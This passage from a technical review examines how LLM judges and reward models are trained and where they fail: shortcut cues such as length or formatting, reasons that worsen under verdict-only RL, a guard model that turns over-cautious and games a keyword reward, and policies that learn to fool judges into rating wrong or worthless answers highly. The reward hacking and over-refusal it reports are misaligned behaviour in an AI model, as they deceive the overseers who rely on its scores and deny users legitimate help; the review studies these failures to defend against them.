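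*LeanPRM* (2026) obtains labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The method pairs each step of an ordinary written proof with a formal version, checks the formal step and uses the result to label the written step. The trained judge reads only ordinary language. With the same base model, recipe and number of updates, a judge trained on this data beat one trained on the older, human-labelled PRM800K on four of five benchmarks, including by 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench. This supports the case for newer data, although the two datasets differ in more than the strength of the models that generated them.

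*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses the judge to help label new proofs as its proof-writing model improves. The judge writes several analyses of each proof, and further checks test whether the faults it found are real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof receives that score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof receives full marks. The remaining proofs go to human experts or are dropped. This saves a great deal of human work, but if every analysis misses a subtle error, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as correct. Stronger models may make more errors of this kind.

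Replacing a judge also makes old and new scores hard to compare. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) shows that scores can change with the judge even when the answers stay the same. Good BackCompatibility doesn't prevent this, because two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual answers. A developer tracking progress over time should therefore rescore the old answers with the new judge.

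### Would online RL help?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Singh's experiment with judges trained by GRPO. The DPO results can't substitute for such a study, for the reasons given in the first section. J1, which was trained with GRPO, did well on JudgeBench, but its score covers only answers from GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as the generator improves.

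Whether GRPO helps a judge assess stronger models may depend on why judges lose accuracy on them. A GRPO judge writes new judgements during training, but the answers it judges still come from a fixed dataset. A judge trained on weak models' answers would therefore see only those models' mistakes, whether the developer used GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. If judges lose accuracy because stronger models make unfamiliar mistakes, GRPO offers no obvious remedy. It could help if the cause is that reasoning copied from a teacher fails on unfamiliar answers, since a GRPO judge practises its own reasoning.

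The nearest later evidence comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges, using pairs of human-written Reddit stories labelled by a larger judge. On held-out pairs, judges trained by GRPO with reasoning were more accurate than label-only SFT judges at every size. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons scored 60.0 per cent untrained, 64.7 after distillation from Qwen3-32B and 83.2 after GRPO. RL therefore led by 18.5 points when both methods used reasoning, but the teacher's judgements may not have matched the larger judge's labels, on which GRPO trained directly.

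The GRPO judges' greater accuracy on human-written stories didn't reliably make them more useful on text from a model. When Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train policies, the label-only SFT judges usually produced better policies. This doesn't test the judges on stronger generators, because a policy in training adapts to its judge, whereas a newly released model usually hasn't been trained against it. The two kinds of judge also differed in whether they reasoned, as well as in how they were trained. Still, the result suggests that a GRPO judge's lead on familiar text may not last when the source of the text changes.

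Even for SFT and DPO, the measured losses are weak evidence about how judges will perform on the newest models. The best generator in Singh's experiment solved half of the DeepScaleR problems, and all nine generators are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. If mistakes keep getting harder to find as models improve, the loss over a larger jump in generator strength could be well above 3.6 points. A developer can measure it by collecting a few hundred answers with known verdicts from each new model and testing the current judge on them before relying on its scores.

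## Can rewarding only the verdict teach a judge shortcuts?

An outcome reward depends only on the verdict, so RL pushes a judge to rely on a superficial cue whenever that cue predicts the labels better than the judge can by reading the answers. In 2026, three teams compared the reasons judges wrote before and after such training. In most of their experiments, the verdicts became slightly more accurate but the reasons got worse.

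### A cue that pays better than reading

Suppose the longer answer is right in 90 per cent of the training pairs. One judge always picks the longer answer. Another reads both answers and picks the right one 85 per cent of the time, whatever their lengths. If the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the first judge averages 0.90 and the second 0.85, so training favours picking by length. The first judge would also score higher on a test using new pairs from the same source.

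A developer then uses both judges on a new policy that writes long answers whether or not it can solve the problem, so length is now unrelated to quality. The judge that relies on length drops to 0.50, the same as guessing, while the judge that reads the answers stays at 0.85.

The outcome reward gives a judge that uses length little reason to also read. If reading errors are unrelated to length, the two cues disagree on 22 per cent of the pairs. Length is right and reading wrong on 13.5 per cent of all pairs, and the reverse is true on 8.5 per cent. The best verdict therefore follows length every time, and a judge that also reads still scores 0.90. Reading would raise the reward only if the judge could tell when its own reading was reliable.

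Ordinary GRPO can strengthen a judge's reliance on a cue such as length because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four of the eight judgements in a group are based on length and four on reading the answers, and each of the reading-based judgements has an independent 15 per cent chance of error. If the longer answer is right and one reading-based judgement is wrong, that judgement is the only error in the group and gets an advantage of −2.65. If the longer answer is wrong and all four reading-based judgements are right, the length-based judgements get only −1.00 each. Averaged over all possible outcomes, GRPO would push this judge towards length even if the longer answer were right in only 82 per cent of pairs, although reading would be right in 85 per cent.

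Length is the best-known shortcut, but there are others. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how a model learns to reward flattery when the preferred answers in its training data mostly agree with the user. Order bias, which EIS-GRPO targets, is different because the reward does not encourage it. When the order is random, always choosing the first response earns only 0.50.

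### Supervised fine-tuning can learn the same cue

Label-only SFT also trains the judge only on the verdict. A judge that picks the longer answer with 90 per cent confidence has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.42 for one that reads the answers and chooses with 85 per cent confidence. SFT therefore also pushes the judge towards choosing by length.

| What the judge uses | Average reward in training | Label-only SFT loss | Accuracy once length stops mattering |
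|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Content | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Both, following length when they disagree | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The last row shows a small difference in SFT's favour. The SFT loss depends on the judge's confidence, so reading lowers it by letting the judge be surer when both cues agree. The outcome reward is the same with or without reading. But an SFT judge that uses both cues still follows length whenever they conflict, so its verdicts fail in the same way on the new policy's answers.

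Trace distillation offers more protection because the target includes the reasons. In the train question from the first section, the teacher might write that Response B takes the minutes the wrong way round. To predict that sentence, the judge has to find the mistake, and the response's length doesn't help. But the protection depends on the quality of the teacher's reasons. A teacher that already has the right verdict can invent a plausible justification for it, and if the teacher relies on formatting, the judge will learn to do the same.

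### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

To find out whether a judge relies on a shortcut, researchers can compare its written reasons with reference reasons for the same verdict. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. They call this spurious correctness and measure it as a share of the right verdicts:

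$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{number of right verdicts with unsound reasons}}{\text{number of right verdicts}}.$$

If a judge gets 75 of 100 pairs right and a grader rejects its reasons on 30 of those 75, its S-Corr is 40 per cent.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from those behind JudgeLRM and RM-R1, used this measure in *RIGHTDIFF* to track a judge during training. Their judge lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the responses on each criterion and gives a verdict.

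The judge first learned this procedure by trace distillation on 50,000 pairs. To guard against invented justifications, the team hid the right verdict from the teacher, a large Qwen model, and had it write the criteria from its list of differences without access to the responses. The team dropped any trace that reached the wrong verdict or misquoted a response.

For the RL stage, the team chose 5,000 pairs that the distilled judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. One version of the judge received a reward only for its verdict, and another also received a reward for its reasons. The team tested the judge at every stage on pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences.

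| Stage | Accuracy | Reference reasons recovered | S-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no judge training | 68.2 | 42.1 | 27.6 |
| Trace distillation | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Distillation, then GRPO on the verdict alone | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| Distillation, then GRPO on verdict and reasons | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

Trace distillation improved both the verdicts and the reasons. GRPO that rewarded only the verdict then raised accuracy by 0.6 points but reversed more than half of the improvement in reasons. If RightDiff calculates S-Corr as R-Align does, the share of all pairs that the judge got right for sound reasons fell from 66 to 58 per cent. The two GRPO versions earned similar rewards for their verdicts during training, so a developer watching only those rewards would not have noticed that the reasons had got worse.

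Training the 8-billion-parameter judge with GRPO on the verdict alone raised its RewardBench score from 84.2 to 85.4, but lowered its score on the harder RM-Bench from 73.5 to 71.8. A judge that follows style should do worse on RM-Bench, where style can mislead. However, the 1.7-point drop is small enough to be partly chance, unlike the doubling of S-Corr.

The choice of training pairs may have further encouraged shortcuts. Pairs that the judge often gets wrong give GRPO a strong signal, but they are also the pairs on which the judge is least reliable when it reads the responses. If length or formatting still predicts the label on those pairs, relying on that cue would outperform reading by a wider margin than on ordinary pairs.

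### Human reasons, and a mixed result

A model from the same Qwen family as the teacher wrote the reference reasons in RightDiff's test, so the distilled judge might have matched them partly by sharing that family's tendencies. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, avoided this problem. They used reasons that human annotators had written for HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split them into separate points.

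One of their examples is a request for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators gave four reasons for preferring Response B, including that Response A omits the game's name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose Response B. The larger model, o3, checked the lengths and identified three of the four reasons. The smaller model identified none of them, and praised Response B for its emojis and for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

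Wang and colleagues trained Qwen judges with GRPO, rewarding only the verdict. The share of the reasons given by human annotators that the judges recovered fell from 25.1 to 21.1 per cent on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9 to 16.8 per cent on creative writing, which had different annotators. These are modest drops from a low starting point, and even the best models in the comparison recovered only about 40 per cent. Two careful people might list different reasons for the same choice, so a missing reason doesn't prove that a judgement is unsound.

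The kinds of reason the judge gave changed more sharply. The share of its points that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 per cent before training to 62 per cent after training on the verdict alone. The judge also moved from citing specific evidence to making vaguer claims, such as that one response was more detailed. Wang and colleagues conclude that checking evidence added too little to the reward for the judge to keep doing it.

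Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with PPO and a reward for the verdict alone. Their results are less uniform.

| Judge and test | Accuracy before and after RL | S-Corr before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 |
| 14B, PPE | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 |
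| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 |
| 8B, PPE | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 |

The larger judge's reasons got worse on all three tests, while its accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points. The smaller judge's reasons barely changed. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points with almost the same S-Corr, so it got more pairs right for sound reasons than before. Outcome-only RL can therefore teach sound judging when the judge still has room to improve on what the reward measures. The larger judge started out more accurate on every test and gained less, which may be why it drifted towards shortcuts, but two models are too few to establish this.

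These S-Corr values also depend on the grader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Its own S-Corr on PPE was 1.6 per cent, the lowest of any model, although its accuracy of 62.7 per cent was below that of the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge. Judges evidently score better on this measure if they reason like Gemini. That bias matters less when comparing a judge before and after RL than when comparing different models.

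### Paying for the reasons as well

All three teams reduced the problem by changing the reward while keeping RL. RightDiff multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[v = v^*]\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in\sigma} s_{ij},$$

where $K$ is the number of reference reasons, $\sigma$ pairs each of the judge's claims with at most one reference reason, and $s_{ij}$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well claim $i$ expresses reason $j$. A separate model gives the scores. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons.

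In the first section's example, six of eight judgements were right, and an outcome reward gave each of those six an advantage of +0.58. If three of the six recover 80 per cent of the reference reasons and the other three recover 20 per cent, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, and the two wrong verdicts get 0. The well-reasoned judgements then get an advantage of +1.26 and the wrong ones −1.11. The poorly reasoned ones get −0.52, so training now discourages them even though their verdicts are right.

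A judge can also game a reward for reasons, either by listing dozens of differences so that some match the reference reasons or by making one broad claim that seems to cover several of them. RightDiff counts only the judge's first claims, up to the number of reference reasons, and lets each claim match only one reason. Chen and colleagues removed these rules one at a time to see how the 8-billion-parameter judge would behave.

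| Reward in the RL stage | RewardBench | RM-Bench | S-Corr | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL stage | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
| Verdict and reasons added together | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Multiplied, no limit on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Multiplied, one claim may match several reasons | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
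| Full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Without the limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. This padding lowered its RM-Bench score by only 0.9 points, and it still scored far higher than the judge trained on the verdict alone. Letting a claim match several reasons hurt performance more. Among the variants that scored reasons, adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them worked worst, because the judge could still earn credit for plausible comments after choosing the wrong response.

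When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, their judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Their final reward multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict, as RightDiff's does, and gives more credit when the reasons that match human ones come early in the list. On HelpSteer3, the judge trained with this reward recovered 37.2 per cent of the human reasons, compared with 21.1 per cent for the judge trained on the verdict alone. On creative writing it recovered 25.3 per cent, only slightly more than the untrained model's 23.9 per cent, so much of the improvement did not carry over to a new subject.

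The verdicts improved too, including on tests from other sources. Both halves of this comparison use the same starting models, data and RL method.

| Judge | RM-Bench, verdict reward | RM-Bench, verdict and reasons | JudgeBench, verdict reward | JudgeBench, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

Both versions used GRPO, so the weakness comes from what the reward measures rather than from learning from sampled outputs. But the better judges also received the human annotators' reasons as well as their choices. An SFT judge trained on those reasons might have improved too.

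The remedy loses one of RL's main practical advantages, that it needs only labels. RightDiff and R-Align need a strong model to write reference reasons for every training pair, and Wang and colleagues need people to write them. A developer who has such reasons could also use them for trace distillation. In RightDiff, RL with the full reward after distillation added 1.9 points on RewardBench and 2.6 on RM-Bench, about as much as RL after distillation added in RM-R1.

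### When the source of a prompt gives away its label

A guard model can learn a shortcut from how its developers assembled the training data. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built GuardAdvisor from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It labels a prompt as harmful or harmless and explains why, and the main model receives the explanation as advice instead of having to refuse. The team combined more than 55 public datasets and used most of the data for SFT and a separate part for GRPO.

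The guard became over-cautious as the amount of SFT data increased. Its accuracy rose on harmful prompts and fell on harmless ones, while the average hardly changed. After SFT alone, it judged 97.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts correctly but only 69.0 per cent of the harmless ones.

RL did not automatically correct this. When the harmless prompts in the RL stage resembled those in SFT, the guard earned a nearly perfect reward in training, but its accuracy on harmless test prompts got worse. Huang and colleagues give no figures for that run. They responded by requiring the RL stage to include a minimum number of harmless datasets that SFT had not used.

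The training data may have allowed a shortcut, though the team did not test for one. About two-thirds of the harmful training prompts came from a single collection, WildJailbreak, while the harmless ones were mostly exam questions, mathematics, code and ordinary instructions. A guard could separate the two groups by the style of each source rather than by what the user wanted. In the test, 70 per cent of the harmless prompts came from ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, which include harmless requests that look suspicious. New harmless datasets in the RL stage would make style a less reliable guide.

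| Training | Accuracy on harmless prompts | Accuracy on harmful prompts | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.0 | 97.8 | 83.4 |
| With RL, one unseen dataset | 75.2 | 96.0 | 85.6 |
| With RL, seven unseen datasets | 87.5 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| With RL, and balanced categories | 95.1 | 86.0 | 90.5 |

Going from one unseen dataset to seven raised accuracy on harmless prompts by 12.3 points but lowered it on harmful prompts by 11.7. Only balancing the categories improved both. Compared with SFT alone, the final guard made about 1,490 fewer errors on the 5,711 harmless test prompts and 360 more on the 3,063 harmful ones. An operator who expects few attacks might welcome that, but the guard missed more harm, as did several other RL-trained guards.

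The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL, because it includes no guard that continued SFT on the new datasets. GuardAdvisor's reward also isn't a pure outcome reward, since another model checks both that the label is right and that the explanation agrees with the label and the reference explanation. This check is useful, but it can't reveal a shortcut in the data if the guard learns to attach a suitable explanation to each style of prompt.

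An earlier version of the reward counted matching keywords, and the guard learned to exploit it. It could label a prompt harmful, explain why the prompt was harmless and still score well. The keyword reward approached its maximum within the first six training steps.

### Changing the cue to see whether the judgement changes

A judge's written reasons are indirect evidence of how it reached its verdict, because it might choose an answer by length and then write a convincing justification based on content. Kazemi Rad and colleagues built a comparison of verdicts with and without reasoning into their reward. This shows whether the reasoning affected the verdict, but reasoning that relied on a shortcut could affect it too.

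A more direct test changes the suspected cue without changing the content. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this for Bradley–Terry reward models, which are judges that are not trained by RL and write no reasoning. These models give each response a single score and learn from labelled pairs by lowering $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

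DynaCF edits the preferred response by simple rules that remove formatting, padding or stock phrases, and checks that the main content survives. It then measures how much the margin changes:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|m - m_k| + \mu\cdot(\text{share of edits that reverse the preference}), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s),$$

where $m_k$ is the margin after edit $k$, $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversal, and $w$ is the weight of the pair in training. If the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.9 after one edit and to 0.7 after another, the average change is 0.4 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.6. If the only edit takes the margin from 1.2 to −0.1, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

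In the length example, this would remove the reward for favouring longer answers. With 100 pairs and a judge that relies entirely on length, shortening the right answer would reverse the judge's preference on the 90 pairs where that answer is longer, so each of those pairs would have a weight of 0.1. The 10 pairs where the right answer is shorter could keep their full weight of 1. Choosing the longer answer would then be correct for 9 of the total weight of 19, or 47 per cent, and the judge would do better by reading the answers.

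On the hardest part of RM-Bench, DynaCF raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 41.3 to 50.0 and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.8 to 54.4. Scores on the easy part hardly changed. The smaller model had been doing worse than guessing, which suggests that polish was misleading it. DynaCF only brought it up to the level of guessing, so removing a shortcut doesn't by itself teach a model to recognise the better answer.

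When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's score on the hard part fell to 38.5, lower than with no reweighting at all. An untrained model hasn't learned which cues earn reward, so its reactions to the edits are a poor basis for the weights. A developer therefore can't remove shortcuts from a dataset once and assume this will work for every judge.

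Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, also applies to Bradley–Terry reward models rather than judges trained by RL. It measures a list of suspected cues, such as length, tone and flattery, in every response. Part of its loss penalises the squared correlation between the model's scores and each cue across a batch. Before scaling, a correlation of 0.8 with length adds 0.64 to the penalty, while a correlation of 0.2 adds only 0.04.

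The other part requires a larger margin when two responses have similar cues. If they are equally long and equally polite, only the content can explain why one is better, so these pairs have more influence on what the model learns. Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on unfamiliar preference data. But a cue can be partly legitimate. A longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more of the question, and a strong penalty on length would teach the model to ignore the added coverage.

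Neither team tried its method on a judge trained by RL, but the edits would be easy to build into an outcome reward. The judge would be rewarded only if it chose the right response both before and after an edit, much as J1 had to be right in both orders. In the length example, if the edit made the right answer the shorter one, a judge that always chose the longer answer would get no reward. A judge that read the answers would average between 0.72 and 0.85, depending on how often it made the same mistakes both times. Testing both versions would double the number of judgements per pair, and it would catch only the cues the developer had thought to edit.

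## What happens when a policy is trained against the judge?

When a judge provides the reward, any answer that it overrates gets extra reward. Training then makes the policy write more answers of that kind, so the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by a team at Meta and Yale, provides the most direct test of how a judge's training affects the policy trained against it. By the end of training, policies were hacking both the judges trained by label-only SFT and those trained by RL alone. Only policies whose judge was trained by trace distillation followed by RL scored well with a stronger judge, and those high scores did not reflect good answers.

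### How training magnifies a rare mistake

As explained in the first section, the best possible policy under a penalty for drift is the original model with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 9 and correctly gives 6 to almost all of the original model's answers. But one answer in 10,000 is worthless and contains something that makes the judge give it 9. With $\beta = 0.3$, the probability of the worthless answers relative to the others rises by a factor of $\exp(3/0.3)$, about 22,000, and their share of the output rises from 0.01 per cent to 69 per cent.

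A static test, which scores a judge on a fixed set of answers, would almost certainly miss this flaw. The Meta and Yale team tested its judges on 738 examples, and a test of that size would contain, on average, 0.07 answers that reveal it.

A stronger penalty would help. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only 20 and the worthless answers stay at 0.2 per cent. But the penalty would hold back genuine improvements just as much, because the formula applies equally to all reward.

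### One gold-standard judge and its students

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the team treated scores from gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model, as correct. This gold-standard judge scored answers from Tulu 3, a public collection of preference data, in whole numbers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, using about 164,000 examples, and then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. The team then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. A policy is hacking its judge if its scores from that judge rise while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fall.

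Some of the smaller judges learned by label-only SFT to give a score directly. Others copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning along with its scores, then continued with GRPO. The team also trained judges by GRPO alone. The GRPO reward depended on the distance between the judge's score $\hat{s}$ and the gold-standard score $s$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

with −1 for an output that contained no valid score. If the gold-standard score is 7, a judge that gives 5 earns 0.95 and one that gives 1 earns 0.56. This is an outcome reward.

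The team used GRPO to train policies starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained for up to 1,200 steps, normally without a penalty for drift, on prompts the judges had not seen. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, to distinguish answers that would otherwise tie. For example, if the judge gave a probability of 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, the reward was 7.7.

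### Similar judges, opposite results

The team first used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on the 738 test examples. Alpha is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large differences in score more than small ones.

| Judge | Training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies trained on this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
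| Qwen3-14B | Label-only SFT | 87.82 | Hacking by the end |
| Qwen3-14B, given criteria for each request | Label-only SFT | 89.72 | Hacking by the end |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO alone | 85.10 | Hacking by the end |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO alone | 85.99 | Hacking by the end |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation, then GRPO | 85.94 | High scores from gpt-oss-120b |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation, then GRPO | 89.34 | High scores from gpt-oss-120b |

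The 8-billion-parameter judge trained by GRPO alone and the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge scored almost the same on the static test, at 85.99 and 85.94. But policies trained against the larger judge hacked it, while those trained against the smaller one received high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Policies also hacked the judge with the highest agreement in the table, a label-only judge given criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request.

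The paper also gives the figure of 85.99 for another 8-billion-parameter judge, which was distilled from shorter reasoning, so one of the two may be a copying error. But the results for the 14-billion-parameter judges support the same conclusion.

A larger label-only judge delayed the hacking and let the policy reach a higher peak first, but didn't prevent it. A drift penalty didn't prevent the hacking either, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Those weights are smaller than the $\beta$ in the example above, but GRPO also rescales the rewards, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

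The team found the same contrast with pairwise judges. On a static test, a label-only judge chose the same answer as gpt-oss-120b in 90.0 per cent of pairs, and a judge trained by distillation and GRPO did so in 94.8 per cent. The policy hacked the label-only judge when trained against it, but received high scores from gpt-oss-120b when trained against the distillation and GRPO judge. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Comparing every answer with every other made training take about six times as long, so the team tested pairwise judges with only one policy.

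### What the RL stage contributed

These results do not favour RL over SFT. A judge trained by GRPO alone wrote out its reasoning and learned from its own outputs, but policies hacked it much as they hacked the label-only judges. The successful judges had also been trained by SFT on the gold-standard judge's reasoning.

According to the Meta and Yale team, the GRPO stage after distillation improved the judges mainly by cutting the rate of malformed outputs, such as endless repetition, from 5–10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. This matters in policy training, where GRPO compares eight answers at a time. If 5 to 10 per cent of judgements fail independently, 34 to 57 per cent of groups contain at least one failure. At a 1 per cent failure rate, only 8 per cent do. The team doesn't report a matched comparison of policies trained against a distilled judge before and after the judge's GRPO stage,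 so it's unclear whether that stage was necessary.

Policies hacked a judge distilled from gpt-oss-120b's shortest reasoning (about 43 tokens per judgement) more severely than one distilled from about 200 tokens. On average, policies trained against either judge scored lower than those trained against a judge with about 980 tokens of reasoning. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policies' gold-standard scores eventually fell, though from a higher peak than with a label-only judge of the same size. Policies trained against a Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring but had no judge training made only small gains.

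### Did the policies give better answers?

The high scores came from outputs that misled gpt-oss-120b instead of helping the user. Such outputs also misled GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on a public benchmark.

A likely explanation is that the distilled judges learned their teacher's weaknesses along with its standards. If a policy exploits a weakness that its judge shares with gpt-oss-120b, both scores rise. A judge trained by GRPO alone learns which scores are right on the training data but doesn't copy the reasoning behind them. It may therefore have different weaknesses, and exploiting those doesn't raise the policy's score from gpt-oss-120b.

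If this is right, the experiment shows how closely each judge imitated gpt-oss-120b on unusual outputs, rather than which judge led to better answers. The results with GPT-4.1 suggest that several models share some of these weaknesses, so a second judge is not a sufficient check. The policies' gold-standard scores had risen slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which could easily be mistaken for a breakthrough. The team found the cause by reading the outputs.

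### Accuracy and usefulness can differ without hacking

The most accurate judge may not provide the most useful reward, even when a policy isn't misleading it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared different ways of prompting the same judge to score answers against a list of criteria. The judge either marked each criterion as true or false, or rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false marks in all four settings where the team measured accuracy, but training on ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons.

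Ratings probably helped by producing fewer ties. Suppose a judge gives six of eight answers 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and GRPO gets no signal about which of the six answers is best. A score that is slightly wrong but separates the answers can give GRPO a more useful training signal.

The effect was small. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings raised the policies' scores by an average of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, and several of the gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, true-or-false marks led to better policies in five of eight comparisons. In part of the study, greater accuracy also went with better policies. Judges that gave their verdict before explaining it were the most accurate in five of eight settings and led to the best policies in 12 of 16. The team changed only the prompts, so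 these results don't compare judges trained by RL and SFT.

A more capable judge does seem to help when answers are easier to check. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) trained policies under the same settings using several verifiers, which are judges that decide whether a solution is correct. Its own verifier produced better policies than weaker ones, with reported gains of 1.7 to 6.6 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 1.8 to 6.0 per cent on AIME 2025. A policy probably has fewer ways to earn reward without solving the problem when there is a definite right answer.

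### How deeply a policy can fool a frozen judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how often judges accepted wrong answers as two small Qwen2.5 policies learned to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The judges were general models with no special judge training, and their parameters stayed frozen. They saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The policy's reward rose with the judge's confidence that the solution was right.

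The results below are for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of new problems that the policy solved.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Problems solved, before and after 150 steps |
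|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |

All of these judges accepted many more wrong answers late in training, while the policy solved no more problems than before. Even the best judge accepted simple mistakes. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

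When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy solved 5.4 percentage points more problems. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge produced a gain of more than 4 points. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even when correct answers were rewarded directly, so the judges can't be the only reason it failed to improve. The judges do seem to have caused the large declines.

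To compare judges with different starting points, Wang calculated how many of the wrong answers that a judge would first have rejected it later accepted:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0},$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers accepted and $\text{FPR}_0$ is that share before training. For the 3-billion-parameter judge in the table, this is $(0.86 - 0.265)/(1 - 0.265)$, or about 0.81. Across the 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC at the start tended to have a lower $h$, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, so the relationship could be strong or weak.

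Static tests can therefore partly predict hacking, which seems to conflict with the Meta and Yale results. But Wang's judges varied much more in quality than the Meta and Yale judges in the table above, which all scored within five points of each other. Wang also tested the judges on answers from the same policies that later trained against them, whereas the Meta and Yale judges were tested on answers from other models. Even in Wang's experiment, two judges with similar static scores could differ in $h$. With the larger policy, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had AUCs of 0.702 and 0.697, but $h$ reached 0.98 for the first and 0.80 for the second.

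A larger lead in ability over the policy did not necessarily make a judge safer. In a comparison planned in advance, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, but the smaller policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its lead over the policy.

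### Updating the judge at every step

A developer could respond to hacking by training the judge alongside the policy. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier for mathematics. The verifier reads the question, the correct answer and the policy's solution, then gives a score without writing reasoning. The team first trained it by supervised learning on about 58,700 labelled solutions.

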